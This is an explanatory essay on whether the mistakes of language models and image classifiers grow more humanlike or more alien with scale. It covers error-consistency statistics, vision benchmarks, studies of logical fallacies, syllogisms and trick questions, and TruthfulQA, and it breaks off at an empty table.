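# Do the errors language models make become more humanlike or more alien as they scale?

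## How errors are compared, and the first results from image classifiers

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions, write and reason. Researchers usually grade these models by accuracy, the share of test questions they get right. Accuracy has risen quickly as models have grown, and researchers also study the mistakes that remain. They ask whether these mistakes resemble the ones people make, whether different models make the same ones, and whether either resemblance grows as models improve.

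Accuracy cannot answer these questions. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the two may fail on completely different questions. Exactly one model would then be right on each question, and a person who always knew which to trust would score 100. If both models fail on the same 50, consulting the second after the first gains nothing. The two cases differ in error composition, which is the kinds of mistakes a model makes rather than how many.

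The kinds of errors a model makes matter most to whoever has to catch them. A teacher marking long division knows where pupils tend to slip and checks those steps. Some of that experience transfers if a model's errors are humanlike, meaning that people tend to make them too, on the same questions or with the same wrong answer. But a checker may make the same mistakes and so miss them. An alien error is one that people rarely make and do not expect, so a checker may not look for it. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* objects to debates that stop at "well, people make mistakes too", and asks which errors occur and in what patterns. One of its examples is the "reversal curse": a model that has learned a fact in one direction, "A is B", may be unable to produce it in the other.

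### What counts as the same error

Studies of errors can measure which items a system misses, which wrong answer it gives, or whether it repeats that answer when asked again. Studies that measure different things can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a student and a model both miss question 12, but the student chose option B and the model chose D. They made the same error if only the missed question counts, but not if the answers must match. If asked again, the model may choose C or get the question right, in which case it hardly had a fixed error to compare. Researchers call the share of a model's error that comes from such variation between attempts its error-incoherence.

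Recent vision research measures some of these separately. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures both how consistently people misclassify the same images and how consistently they choose the same wrong label. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measures a vision model's accuracy separately from how often it gives people's most common answer, right or wrong. On silhouettes, which ten people had also labelled, a model's accuracy did not predict how closely its answers matched people's.

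Whether models' errors resemble people's is also a separate question from whether they resemble each other's. If early models made scattered mistakes, some of them humanlike, and later models all shared one blind spot that no person has, the later models' errors would be more alike but less humanlike. A study could then correctly report convergence or divergence, depending on whether it compared the models only with each other or only with people.

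"Scale" also has several meanings: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of training data, the computing power used for training, or general capability, often approximated by accuracy on a standard test. These rise together in most commercial models, but a trend along one may not hold along another, as several examples from image classifiers below show.

### Error consistency

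Error consistency, the usual measure for comparing errors item by item, comes from vision research. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted it in *Beyond accuracy* from Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters. It measures how far two systems succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

The calculation needs only a record of right and wrong answers for each system on the same items. The observed overlap is the share of items that both get right plus the share that both get wrong. A high overlap doesn't by itself show that two systems make similar errors, because two very accurate systems agree on most items regardless of which ones they get wrong. For example, two systems that are each right on 95% of the items overlap on 90% of them even if they share no errors.

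So one has to work out how much overlap chance would give. If the systems are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and succeed independently of each other, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Hence:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), takes the overlap in excess of chance and divides it by the largest excess there could be:

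κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means that the systems succeed and fail on the same items no more often than independent ones would. A κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and a negative κ means that one tends to succeed where the other fails.

Suppose system A answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and system B answers 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the expected overlap is 0.74. If the observed overlap is 0.82, then κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. This small rise in overlap means the systems share three times as many errors as expected. A misses 100 questions and B misses 200, so they would share 20 misses by chance. An overlap of 0.82 requires them to share 60, which is more than half of A's errors.

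At most, the two systems could share all 100 of A's misses. The overlap would then be 0.90 and κ about 0.62, which is the highest κ this pair can reach. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show that only systems of equal accuracy can reach every value of κ, and that κ is zero if exactly one system never errs. They also prove that if one of two equally accurate systems copied some of its responses from the other and produced the rest independently, κ would be the share it copied. When accuracies differ, κ includes an extra factor for the mismatch, so it reflects both how similar the error patterns are and how similar the scores are. If a model overtakes people in accuracy, its κ with them can therefore fall simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

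κ is also limited because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If one system mistakes a bear for a dog and another mistakes it for a truck, κ counts them as agreeing. Goel and colleagues devised a variant for language models, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities a model assigns to its options.

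The natural standard for judging the κ between a model and a person is the κ between two people. This is far below 1, because people differ in eyesight and attention and make some of their mistakes at random. If a model's κ with people equals the κ that people have with each other, its pattern of successes and failures matches a person's as well as another person's does. The κ between people also depends on the test. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* reports that people's agreement about errors differs markedly between mildly and extremely distorted images, and that people are at chance level on the most distorted ones. Longer viewing does not help either, according to Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. People then make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes come from lapses of attention and slips of the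 hand. The comparison also slightly favours people. Two people usually have similar accuracies, as Klein and colleagues note, so their highest possible κ is greater than that of a person and a much better or worse model.

### Convolutional networks and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to sixteen convolutional neural networks, the type of program that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. All were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. In the human experiments, observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair. The researchers converted the networks' thousand finer ImageNet labels, many of them dog breeds, to the same 16 categories.

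People and networks each classified about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly, which leaves few errors to compare. Most of the evidence therefore comes from altered images, each shown to ten people. These were 160 silhouettes, 160 line drawings, and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with a clock's texture.

On the cue-conflict images, people had an average κ of 0.331 with each other. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, which was built to resemble the primate visual system and was then the leading model of it on another benchmark, had 0.066. AlexNet, from 2012, had 0.080, so eight years of better networks had not made errors on these images more humanlike. The networks agreed much more with one another. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 reached 0.711, and on line drawings DenseNet-121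 and ResNet-18, two networks with quite different designs, reached 0.793. On all three kinds of altered image, networks were more consistent with other networks than people were with other people. These shared errors that are not humanlike are the clearest early evidence that the two axes are separate.

More capable networks, as measured by accuracy on ImageNet, were more consistent with people on silhouettes, less consistent on ordinary photographs, and no more consistent on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

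Some of this probably comes from how κ is calculated. With shape counted as the right answer, people averaged about 78% on the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 got 18%. For accuracies that far apart, κ cannot exceed roughly 0.12, so the network's 0.068 is more than half the maximum, a much better result than the comparison with 0.331 suggests. The silhouette results are limited in a similar way. The weakest network was right 24% of the time and the strongest 56%, against 75% for people, and the highest possible κ rises from about 0.19 to about 0.59 between those two networks. That rise may account for part of the encouraging trend. Comparing the consistency among networks with the consistency among people is reasonably fair, because accuracies were similar within each group, though low for the networks and high for people.

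People are known to classify the cue-conflict images by shape and most ImageNet networks by texture, which may partly explain why the networks failed where people did not. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks whose training included different amounts of artificially restyled pictures. As the share of choices by shape (the "shape bias") rose from about 21% to 81%, κ with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.066 to 0.195. But relying more on shape does not always make a network's errors more like people's. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training of a ResNet on altered images raised its shape bias but lowered its error consistency with people.

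### Much more training data

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, using 17 sets of distorted or restyled images and 85,120 responses from 90 people. The participants sat in a darkened room and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds before a patch of visual noise replaced it. Several people saw the same images, so the researchers could also calculate κ between people. The 52 models varied in design and training method, and their training sets contained from about one million to about one billion images. For each model, the researchers averaged κ over people, then over strengths of distortion, then over the 17 sets.

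| Model | Training images | Accuracy on the altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 0.434 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 0.706 | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 0.733 | 0.206 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 0.672 | 0.252 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.211 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.169 |

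In a regression across all 52 models, larger training sets were linked to higher κ, and the effect was statistically strong, but individual models did not always follow this trend. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text from the web, came closest to people. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate model, and well above people, but its errors were about as consistent with theirs as AlexNet's were. κ barely rose for the ResNet-50 design when its training set became hundreds of times larger, and it fell slightly for ViT-L when its data grew fourteenfold. Network size was no better a predictor. Six BiT-M networks of different sizes, all trained on the same 14 million images, had κ values from 0.204 to 0.252, with no consistent relation to size.

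The average also hides a difference between image sets. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On the other twelve, the models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models were no more consistent with people. This is roughly what one would expect if κ tends to be higher when the two accuracies are closer, because improvement narrows the gap until a model reaches human accuracy and then widens it. The accuracy gap can't be the whole explanation, though. Given average accuracies of 0.83 for Noisy Student and 0.72 for people, κ could have been as high as about 0.69, but it was 0.169. The real ceiling is lower, since the accuracy gap is wider on some individual sets, but Noisy Student does seem to miss different pictures than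 people do.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that what set CLIP apart was its training method and network design working in combination. The training method gave poor results when they applied it to a ResNet-50. Better labels didn't explain the difference, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images relabeled by CLIP did no better than an ordinary one. The quantity of data was presumably not the cause either, since Noisy Student had nearly as much.

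The researchers also hypothesized that models share errors because those trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, incidental features that happen to predict the label. If so, training data should affect shared errors more than design does, and the results mostly fit this. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68 with each other. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a restyled version of it, had a κ of 0.10. For cue-conflict images, the figures were 0.59 and 0.27. Silhouettes hardly showed the effect, at 0.71 and 0.67, and the researchers acknowledged that the hypothesis might be wrong.

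### Very large models and blurred pictures

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues at Google tested the effect of size directly in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). They trained what was then the largest vision model of its type on about four billion images, and reported the most humanlike error patterns yet on the 2021 benchmark. The model's shape bias reached 87%, against 96% for people and 20 to 30% for most models. The gain in error consistency looks smaller in hindsight. Wolff and colleagues list one version of the model at 0.26, and OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open successor to CLIP, at 0.28. CLIP itself had already reached about the same level in 2021, with a smaller network than OpenCLIP's and about a fifth of the data.

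The next advance seemed to come from generative models. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used Imagen, a program that generates pictures from text, to classify images. Imagen had not been trained to classify, but it reached a κ of 0.31 with people. On cue-conflict images, ordinary classifiers made errors similar to each other's, while the errors of generative models were similar to people's. This raised the possibility that learning to produce images gives a model something closer to human vision.

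Wolff and colleagues found a more ordinary explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, removing fine detail. When they shrank the pictures they gave OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 in the same way, without retraining it, its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.35. A simple blur raised it to 0.37, compared with 0.43 for people with each other. They think the blur works because it imitates the eye, since people take in little fine detail in a 200-millisecond glance. Consistent with this, a filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity did about as well (0.365).

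The blur also cut the model's accuracy on the altered images from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as the human average. This match is likely part of the reason κ rose, and Wolff and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy may be necessary. But matching human accuracy is not enough, since Imagen came just as close, at 0.71, and had a κ of only 0.31. Wolff and colleagues also computed the best κ that any system could achieve on this benchmark at each level of accuracy. It peaks at 0.674 for a system that is right 67% of the time and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a perfect classifier cannot be humanlike on this test. They believe the formula is not the only source of this conflict between accuracy and humanlike errors, because a machine that sees better than people must be using features that people do not use.

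Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reach a similar view from three benchmarks of behaviour and brain activity. They report that networks used to become more like primates as they improved, but that the resemblance is levelling off, and in some cases declining, as accuracy reaches or passes the human level. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), by contrast, likeness to primate behaviour kept rising as model size and data were increased separately, and only the match to brain recordings levelled off. The two papers use different measures and models, so they need not contradict each other. Likeness may rise until models reach human accuracy and then stall or fall, which would fit the split between the five and the twelve image sets, but neither paper settles this.

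The gap remains on a harder test built for models trained on web-scale data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found κ between 0.15 and 0.45 and judged the behavioural differences between people and machines to be still quite large. Each participant saw different images, so the study has no human–human κ for comparison.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Most of these values of κ came without error bars. Klein and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing trials at random from the existing data thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recomputing κ each time to see how much it varies. With 400 trials, a 95% interval for a single κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 study, and many of that study's conditions had fewer than 400 images. Averaging over many conditions narrows the interval,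 but when Klein and colleagues reran the full 2021 calculation, every model's interval still overlapped a neighbour's. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and uses the same human data, any of the top ten except the leader could have been in second place.

Even under this analysis, people are more consistent with each other than the 2021 models were with people. Most of the finer comparisons did not hold up, and the small gaps in the table above, such as 0.222 against 0.206 for ViT-L, are not evidence of a real difference. Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%, because near-perfect scores make κ unstable and its estimates too low.

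### What does not carry over to language

People in these experiments had a fifth of a second to look at each image, a limit the researchers chose to keep slower mental processing out of the comparison. Someone answering a logic problem or an exam question has time to think, and their mistakes come from misreading, missing knowledge or bad reasoning. Wolff and colleagues' explanation concerns the optics and early processing of the eye, so it has no obvious counterpart for these mistakes.

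The training material differs even more. An ImageNet classifier learns from photographs and category labels, which contain no information about which objects people confuse at a glance. A language model learns from what people have written, including their misconceptions and bad arguments, so it can acquire human mistakes by imitation. The classifiers could not, which makes the vision results poor grounds for predicting whether a language model's errors will become more or less humanlike with scale.

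When image classifiers choose from 16 fixed categories, it is reasonable enough to record only whether each answer is right or wrong. In language, the particular wrong answer often carries most of the information, and it can change from one attempt to the next because models usually produce text with some randomness. Vision researchers could also add noise to the images until both people and machines made plenty of mistakes, but there is no comparable way to make a question about history or medicine harder. Current models score far above 90% on many older tests, and κ is least reliable when accuracy is that high.

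## Logical fallacies in 38 language models

Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people repeatedly draw certain invalid conclusions, so logic is a good place to look for human mistakes that language models have picked up from their training text. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on problems designed to produce such fallacies. In the more capable models, predicted human fallacies tended to make up a larger share of the wrong answers. Some other tests of reasoning show nearly the opposite, with humanlike errors becoming less common as models improve.

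### The card problem

To decide which wrong answers count as humanlike, Richardson and colleagues relied on the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, which the philosopher Philipp Koralus developed with several co-authors ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). One of its examples is a card game with two clues:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
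- Sally has a king.

In experiments, about 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. They are wrong, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack, and then Mary need not have an ace.

According to the theory, people treat the either-or clue as a question about whether the ace-and-king or the queen-and-jack alternative is true, and they treat "Sally has a king" as the answer. Roughly, they count how many statements each alternative shares with the new information and keep only the best match. Sally's king matches the ace-and-king alternative, so they drop the other one and conclude that Mary has an ace, although the clues don't prove it.

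The same shortcut often works. When people are told that there is an ace, and that if there is an ace there is also a king, they pick the alternative with the ace in it and correctly conclude that there is a king. No further question would change that conclusion, whereas someone who asks whether Sally might also have a king in the queen-and-jack situation will reconsider that alternative and drop the conclusion about Mary. Koralus calls the state in which further questions don't change a conclusion "erotetic equilibrium" and proved that conclusions which reach it are logically sound.

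If good and bad inferences come from the same habit, as this account holds, a language model could learn the fallacies from text that contains mostly correct reasoning, by getting better at imitating how people think. Removing bad arguments from the training data would not necessarily prevent this.

### Three generations of GPT

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) tested this idea in *Humans in Humans Out* with 61 problems in logic, probability and decision-making, taken mainly from Koralus's book on the theory. The problems include several famous puzzles. In one, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

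When the researchers asked what, if anything, followed, GPT-3 produced a predicted fallacy on 18% of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. The share of correct answers went from 56% to 48% and then to 64%. Predicted fallacies therefore made up about 11 of GPT-3's 27 wrong answers, 20 of GPT-3.5's 32, and 21 of GPT-4's 22.

The result depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they stated the fallacious conclusion and asked whether it followed, the three models accepted it on 18%, 23% and 20% of the problems, which is no significant change. GPT-4 was significantly more likely to produce a fallacy than to endorse one. Three OpenAI models are also weak evidence for a trend, especially since they differ in how they were trained as well as in size. Some of the puzzles were probably in their training data too.

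### Generating 383 new problems

Richardson and colleagues addressed both weaknesses by testing many more models and generating new problems with a program. The program took a few basic patterns of argument from Koralus's book and altered them at random, for instance by negating a statement, adding an alternative, or replacing a name with "all" or "some". It combined the altered premises until the problem had between 4 and 11 basic statements and the theory predicted a definite but logically invalid conclusion. Of the resulting 400 problems, the researchers discarded 17 that did not meet these conditions.

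They then set each problem in one of 12 invented themes, such as alchemy, dream creatures or newly discovered planets, so that models could not rely on memorized examples or knowledge of the world. In one problem, an astronomer knows that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This doesn't follow, because the first statement is always true and the second is also true if only asteroid B is visible. As the theory predicts, the model seems to have overlooked the asteroid because the moon was mentioned repeatedly.

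Each prompt asked what followed from the premises and added that possibly nothing did. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated the answers into formal notation without seeing the premises. One program then checked whether each conclusion followed logically, and another checked whether the theory predicts that people would accept it. An answer counted as a humanlike fallacy if it was invalid and the theory predicted it. The main measure was the share of invalid answers that were humanlike fallacies.

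The researchers measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The share of errors that were predicted fallacies rose with a model's rating. The rank correlation was 0.360 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings), and chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than 3% of the time (p = 0.0265). The share also rose with other measures of capability. For the 19 models with an estimate of training compute, the rank correlation was 0.489 (p = 0.033). For the 9 with scores on HELM, a collection of standard tests, an exponential curve fitted well (r = 0.796, p = 0.010). These models are subsets of the same 38, so the checks make it less likely that the result comes from a quirk in the Arena ratings, but they do not test it on new models.

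Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises. This doesn't change what logically follows, but people commit fewer of these fallacies when the premise that works as an answer comes before the one that works as a question. The models did too. Reversing the premises turned between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38. The share was 68% for GPT-4.5, 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because a model whose answers vary would also lose some fallacies if it saw the same question twice, and the researchers do not report that comparison. Still, the order effect is good evidence that the models resemble people in more than which wrong answers they give.

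### How much the trend can bear

The correlation is modest. In a straight-line fit, Arena rating accounts for about 13% of the variation between models, so it is a weak predictor of what a model's errors will look like. The number of fallacies also varies widely among strong models. The statistics for the reversal test imply roughly 110 fallacies for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for GPT-4o and 25 for GPT-4.5, all among the seven highest-rated models in the study. They imply about two for o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

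Correctness did not improve with capability. The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%, and the correlation with Arena rating was practically zero. This is odd given how much the models differ on other tasks, and the scoring may be partly responsible. Any conclusion that follows from the premises counts as correct, even a repeated premise or the statement that nothing follows. A weak model that gives such answers can therefore score well, while a stronger model that tries to derive something more interesting commits the fallacy.

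Stronger models did not clearly commit more fallacies, as the proportion of all answers that were fallacies had no significant relation to a model's rating. The positive result concerns only the kinds of mistakes models make, and there is a simple explanation for it that has little to do with human psychology. Weak models often misread a complicated question or garble the answer, and such errors match no theory. As models learn to follow the question, garbled answers disappear, and plausible but invalid conclusions make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

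The study used only problems that should trigger a fallacy. That makes sense for studying errors, but the results do not describe reasoning in general. The theory predicts that people will answer many other problems correctly, and a more humanlike model should do so too. The study also did not ask people to solve the 383 problems. Experiments support the theory on short puzzles like Mary's ace, but it is less certain that people given five complicated statements about "darkonium" and "voidite" would make the predicted mistake rather than make a different one or give up. Comparisons with wrong answers that students actually chose do not have this problem.

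Finally, the models had little opportunity to think. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, could use at most 2,400 tokens (pieces of words) for this working, and the published sample prompts include the instruction "I want you to answer immediately." The study gives no separate result for reasoning models. If the fallacies come from dropping alternatives too early, time to reconsider should remove them. The very low count for o1-mini fits this explanation, but it is only one model. Richardson and colleagues claim only a correlation. They suggest that stronger models may have seen more fallacious human reasoning in training, or that training on human feedback may push models towards similar habits.

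### Syllogisms

Syllogisms allow a more direct comparison between models and people, because psychologists have long recorded how people answer them. A syllogism has two premises that link three terms. For example, "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists" together imply that some artists are chemists. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with those of 139 people on all 64 types of syllogism.

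On the 27 types that have a definite conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. Larger models were generally more accurate, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. The syllogisms that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that people usually get wrong. Unlike with the 383 problems, more capable models avoided many human errors here.

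The remaining errors were partly humanlike. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists, and only 3% give the correct answer, that some chemists are not artists. PaLM 2 also gave confident wrong answers on the syllogisms where people are most consistently wrong, and the larger models did this somewhat more often than the smaller ones. The order of the terms influenced the conclusions of all four sizes, as it does for people, but this bias did not clearly grow or shrink with size. These results fit the trend in Richardson and colleagues' data better than one would expect from the accuracy figures, since a model can make fewer mistakes than people while its remaining mistakes become more humanlike.

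The correct answer for the other 37 types of syllogism is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give that answer, but the PaLM 2 models almost never gave it and scored close to 0% on those types. The claim that PaLM 2 models reason more logically than people therefore holds only for the 27 types with a definite conclusion. Meta's Llama 2 models scored about as well as people overall but failed on some syllogisms that people find easy.

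Eisape and colleagues used words with no obvious connection, such as "hunters" and "analysts", to keep beliefs about the world out of the problems. When the content is familiar, people tend to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it follows. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found the same tendency in models, and *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports it in most of the models tested.

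### Trick questions

Trick questions provide the clearest evidence against a steady rise in humanlike errors. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new versions of puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Most people want to say the camera costs 40 cents, but it costs 20.

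The researchers classified each answer as correct, the tempting wrong answer, or another wrong answer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Tempting answers as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (curie) | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
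| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |

Small early models mostly failed to understand the questions. The largest GPT-3 models understood them well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and did so more often than people. ChatGPT mostly avoided that answer, and its remaining mistakes were usually of another kind. The share of errors that were humanlike therefore rose with capability and then fell.

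Some of the fall comes from models writing out their working. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, tempting answers dropped from 80% to 29%, but other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%, because the model often set up or carried out the algebra badly. Reasoning replaced many humanlike errors with less humanlike ones. But when the researchers told ChatGPT-4 not to explain its answers, it still got 88% right and gave the tempting answer only 10% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize this sort of puzzle, which can take very few examples. On one type of puzzle, two solved examples in the prompt raised davinci-003's score from 2% to 92%.

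The two sets of results may therefore describe different stages of the same process. Richardson and colleagues' models faced unfamiliar problems with little time to reason, so most of them may have understood the questions well enough to make the human mistake but not well enough to avoid it. If so, the share of predicted fallacies should eventually decline for these problems too. Testing newer reasoning models on the same problems without the cap would be a fairly easy way to check.

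*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related mistakes that earlier studies found on classic tests. According to The Decoder's *Inconsistent and illogical*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi at University College London gave such tests to seven earlier models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that most wrong answers came from bad arithmetic or inconsistent logic, not human biases. GPT-4 was the most humanlike, with 73.3% of its answers classed that way. But that category includes correct answers, and GPT-4 was right, with a sound explanation, 69.2% of the time, so the 73.3% is weak evidence of how humanlike its errors were.

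### Biases that run backwards

Studies of biased judgment are harder to reconcile. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers 45 models and eight biases, and reports answers consistent with the human bias in 17.8 to 57.3% of cases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) also measured whether models shifted in the direction opposite to the human bias. Kraishan gave seven models from four companies 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and one designed to trigger one of six biases. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifted the way people do.

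Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, was clearly humanlike (+0.163). People choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses, and the models showed this framing effect in the opposite direction (−0.336). Three other biases were also reversed in all seven models, but with only five decisions per bias, those results are not statistically reliable. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected them. A reviewer who checks only for the human version of the framing effect would miss that wording still changes the models' choices.

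Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and the bias did not reliably shrink as they used more tokens, up to about 3,400 per answer. In *DERELAB* (2026), however, thinking suppressed confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to an earlier belief despite new evidence. That bias appeared in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Updating a belief when the facts change has a checkable answer, which may be why reasoning helps more there than with management decisions.

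### Everyday reasoning and current models

The strongest recent evidence that people and models fail alike comes from everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 46 models and 142 people short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often miss this. Small changes in wording matter a great deal. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People who missed a question were much more likely to miss it again later in the session, so these errors are not just lapses of attention.

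The model that matched people best, Gemma-4-12B, was right 61% of the time, against 71% for people. Its results across kinds of scenario had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the parts of the model that respond most to the particular objects in a scenario, its resemblance to people fell sharply, much more than when they switched off the parts that respond to abstract relations. This suggests that the model gets such questions wrong because it relies on what usually happens with the objects involved, such as stoves and soup, and that people may err for the same reason.

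The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less. Studdiford and Lupyan say this is because they avoided common human mistakes. Some of the difference follows arithmetically from their higher accuracy, as with the most accurate image classifiers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to these two models, because the researchers had only right-or-wrong answers for them but had a finer measure of confidence for the open models. The result shows that capable models can avoid many everyday human errors, but it doesn't show that the few errors they still make are unlike people's.

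Arthur (2026) looked at those remaining errors in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Seven reasoning models, one ordinary model and 120 people chose which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a short story. People were right on 82.5% of the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but on only 47.8% of those it got wrong. On stories that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people scored 48.7%. That is close to chance, so some of these stories may have no clear answer, or the official answer may be wrong. Because there are only two options, everyone who misses a story gives the same wrong answer, so the test cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a faulty question.

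Puzzles with many possible wrong answers avoid that difficulty. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied errors on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They had a language model look for small changes to the correct rule that would reproduce each wrong grid exactly, and it found them for about half of the errors, both for people and for reasoning models. On one set of puzzles, the rules that reproduced people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% when the same procedure searched for rules that produce the right answer. People and models both tended to settle for a rule that was too simple or that explained only some of the examples, and how much the models did this depended on how much reasoning effort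 they used. This similarity is in the type of mistake, and a person and a model can both oversimplify the same puzzle but draw different grids.

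## Popular falsehoods and students' wrong answers

Some human mistakes are false claims that people often write down, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck or that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A language model could learn these claims as easily as true ones, and a larger model could learn them better. Researchers have looked for this effect using questions about common misconceptions and exam questions with records of the wrong answers students chose.

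### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the text a model learned from. Other errors come from learning too little, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Lin and colleagues reasoned that larger models should make fewer errors like this one but more imitative falsehoods.

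To test this, they wrote 817 short questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that they expected some people to answer falsely. They tried the early ones on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. They judged the models' full-sentence answers themselves. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" counted as true. They separately rated whether each answer was informative. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

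| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
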